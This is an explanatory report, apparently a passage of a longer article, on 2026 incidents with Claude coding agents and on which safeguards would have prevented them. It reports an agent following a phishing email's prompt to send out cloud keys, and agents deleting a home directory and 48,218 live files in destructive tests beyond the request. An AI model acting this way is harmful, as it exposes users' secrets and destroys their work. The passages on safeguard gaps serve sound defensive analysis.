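In Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, Claude Code followed a prompt that an employee had received by email and sent out keys for Amazon's cloud services in 24 of 25 runs. Claude rarely recognized this attack, but every run used the same prompt, so the 96% rate can't be generalized to other phishing attacks. The engineers thought a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same.

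Cowork's folder limit would have kept Claude from reading the keys, unless the employee had connected the whole home directory or kept a copy of the keys in a connected folder. In either case, whether the theft succeeded would have depended on the network limits. Claude Code's own sandbox would have let Claude read the keys but stopped it from sending them, unless someone had approved the attacker's address.

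By November, auto mode had added obstacles that the exercise did not test. An employee who trusts the email might still approve the first read outside the working folder. The classifier is more likely to stop the upload, because its rules forbid sending secrets outside even at the user's request.

The prompt remained dangerous after the exercise. When researchers shared it on Slack, a colleague pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read Slack. The team added distinctive text to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the instructions.

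### A home directory deleted by a safety test

The developer Sebastien Guillemot lost his home directory in August 2026 while Claude was building a tool for safer file cleanup, according to his X thread *Bad news* (2026). His agents had been filling `/tmp`, a folder for temporary files, with gigabytes of data, so he asked Claude Fable to give each agent its own part of the folder and remove that part afterwards.

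Fable proposed a script to avoid deleting files that an agent was still using. Guillemot said it felt too complicated. Fable then began to critique its own design, which he had not asked it to do. The critique twice set off a safety classifier, separate from the one in auto mode, and the session switched to Claude Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8.

Opus 4.8 noticed that a symbolic link in `/tmp` could lead a cleanup script to files elsewhere on the disk. It wrote a delete script that was supposed to work only in `/tmp`, then tested the restriction by trying to delete Guillemot's home directory. The restriction failed, and Guillemot says few things were left, including the `/tmp` files he had wanted to remove.

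*Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that Guillemot lost a week's work and suggested that the change of model may have contributed. This is possible because weaker models misread situations more often, but nobody has shown that Fable would have chosen a safer test. Guillemot had many files on GitHub, and OpenAI's agent, Codex, reconstructed others from fragments on the disk.

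His posts don't name the product or the permission mode. His description of agents running in terminals suggests Claude Code.

A safer test would use an empty folder in place of the real home directory, but setting that up can also go wrong. In July, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on several reports of GPT-5.6 deleting files. In the most common case, the model tried to point the `$HOME` variable to a temporary folder and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. This happened mostly when users ran Codex with full access and no sandbox. The similar failures suggest that the danger comes more from testing deletions within reach of real files than from one company's model.

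### 48,000 files deleted through Windows links

In September, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer has since deleted the post, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, so the main record is now news reports, which identify the product but not the permission mode.

SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the project as software for analyzing historical stock-options data. Claude had completed most of its tasks before it began rebuilding a test environment. According to Cross, the developer had told it to modify only the copy, not the original.

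The most detailed account is *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026). Claude found that an existing script could not update the copy in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy. The old copy contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk.

Suppose `C:\copy\data` is a junction to `C:\project\data`. A script that empties `C:\copy` should remove the junction without opening it. If it opens the junction as a folder and deletes the files inside, it deletes the originals. Every path it uses still begins with `C:\copy`, so a log of the deletions can look correct.

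The script logged 55,550 deleted files. The developer attributed 7,332 to the old copy and 48,218 to the live project. The script had already finished when Claude warned the developer that it had broken something. It ran for less than the two minutes that Claude Code's prompt allows for an answer.

The script also damaged the project's `.git` folder, and the developer had no current copy on another server. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

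### A professor's syllabus and notes

There is less evidence about William Baude's files. Cross reports that Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude on 4 November to renumber the pages in some old lecture notes. When he returned from lunch, his autumn syllabus and a year of constitutional law notes were gone. He restored them from Dropbox.

Cross writes that Baude described the loss publicly but does not quote him, and no first-hand account has turned up to check the article against. The article also notes that the model and interface are unknown, so this may not have been a Cowork accident.

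If Baude was using Cowork with deletion protection, a permanent deletion should have waited for him to return from lunch and select "Allow". He might have allowed deletions before he left, or Claude might have deleted the files through computer use. Claude might also have overwritten the files, which a user could easily describe as deletion. Claude Code in "accept edits" could have deleted files in its working folder without asking, but nothing in the article indicates that he used it.

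### Which safeguards could have prevented the losses

The permission modes are unknown, so nobody can say which protections failed and which were switched off. The table shows how the November versions of both products would have handled each reported loss, assuming that Claude Code was working in a project folder and that the Cowork user had connected only the folder needed for the job.

| Safeguard | Guillemot's home directory | The 48,218 files | Baude's notes |
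|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's critical-path check | Probably not, if the deletion ran inside a saved script | No, because the command targeted the copy | Only if Claude tried to remove the whole working folder |
| Claude Code's sandbox | Yes | Not available on Windows without WSL2 | Only for files outside the working folder |
| Auto mode's classifier | Possibly | Unlikely | Possibly for a deletion, but not for a direct edit in the working folder |
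| Cowork's folder limit | Yes | Yes, if the app resolved the junctions | Only for files in other folders |
| Cowork's deletion protection | Not needed for code in the cloud sandbox | Unlikely, because the user wanted the old copy deleted | Yes for a deletion, but not for overwriting |

The critical-path check would have stopped Claude from running `rm -rf ~` directly, but Guillemot's files apparently disappeared while Claude was testing a script. Anthropic says the check covers commands and any scripts written inside them, but does not mention scripts saved in separate files. The classifier could have done better, since its input includes both the files Claude writes and the commands that run them.

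The sandbox would have protected Guillemot's home directory, but it would also have interfered with his request, which required changes to `/tmp`. By default, Claude can ask to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox, and bypass mode can approve that without a prompt. Claude Code's strict sandbox mode removes this option. Cowork would have protected his files more firmly because `~` in its cloud sandbox is not his home directory. For the same reason, it could not have cleaned up his computer's temporary files without further access.

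The junctions would have been harder to catch. The developer wanted the old copy deleted, so both a person and a classifier had reason to approve the script. Claude might have found the junctions by listing the folder, but the classifier does not normally receive the output of such commands. Running Claude Code in WSL2, a Linux environment for Windows, would have made the sandbox available, but the sandbox could have protected the live project only if that project was outside the working folder.

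In Cowork, the outcome would have depended on whether the desktop app resolved the junction at `C:\copy\data` before checking the path, as it should with a symbolic link. Anthropic has not published how Cowork treats junctions.

This loss also weakens the argument that Claude can safely edit a programmer's project without review because Git can reverse the changes. Git normally keeps its local history in a folder inside the project, where the same runaway script can delete it. Claude Code protects `.git` from writes it recognizes, but it may not recognize those a script makes through a junction. A programmer whose only history is in the working folder is as vulnerable to such a deletion as an office worker without a backup.
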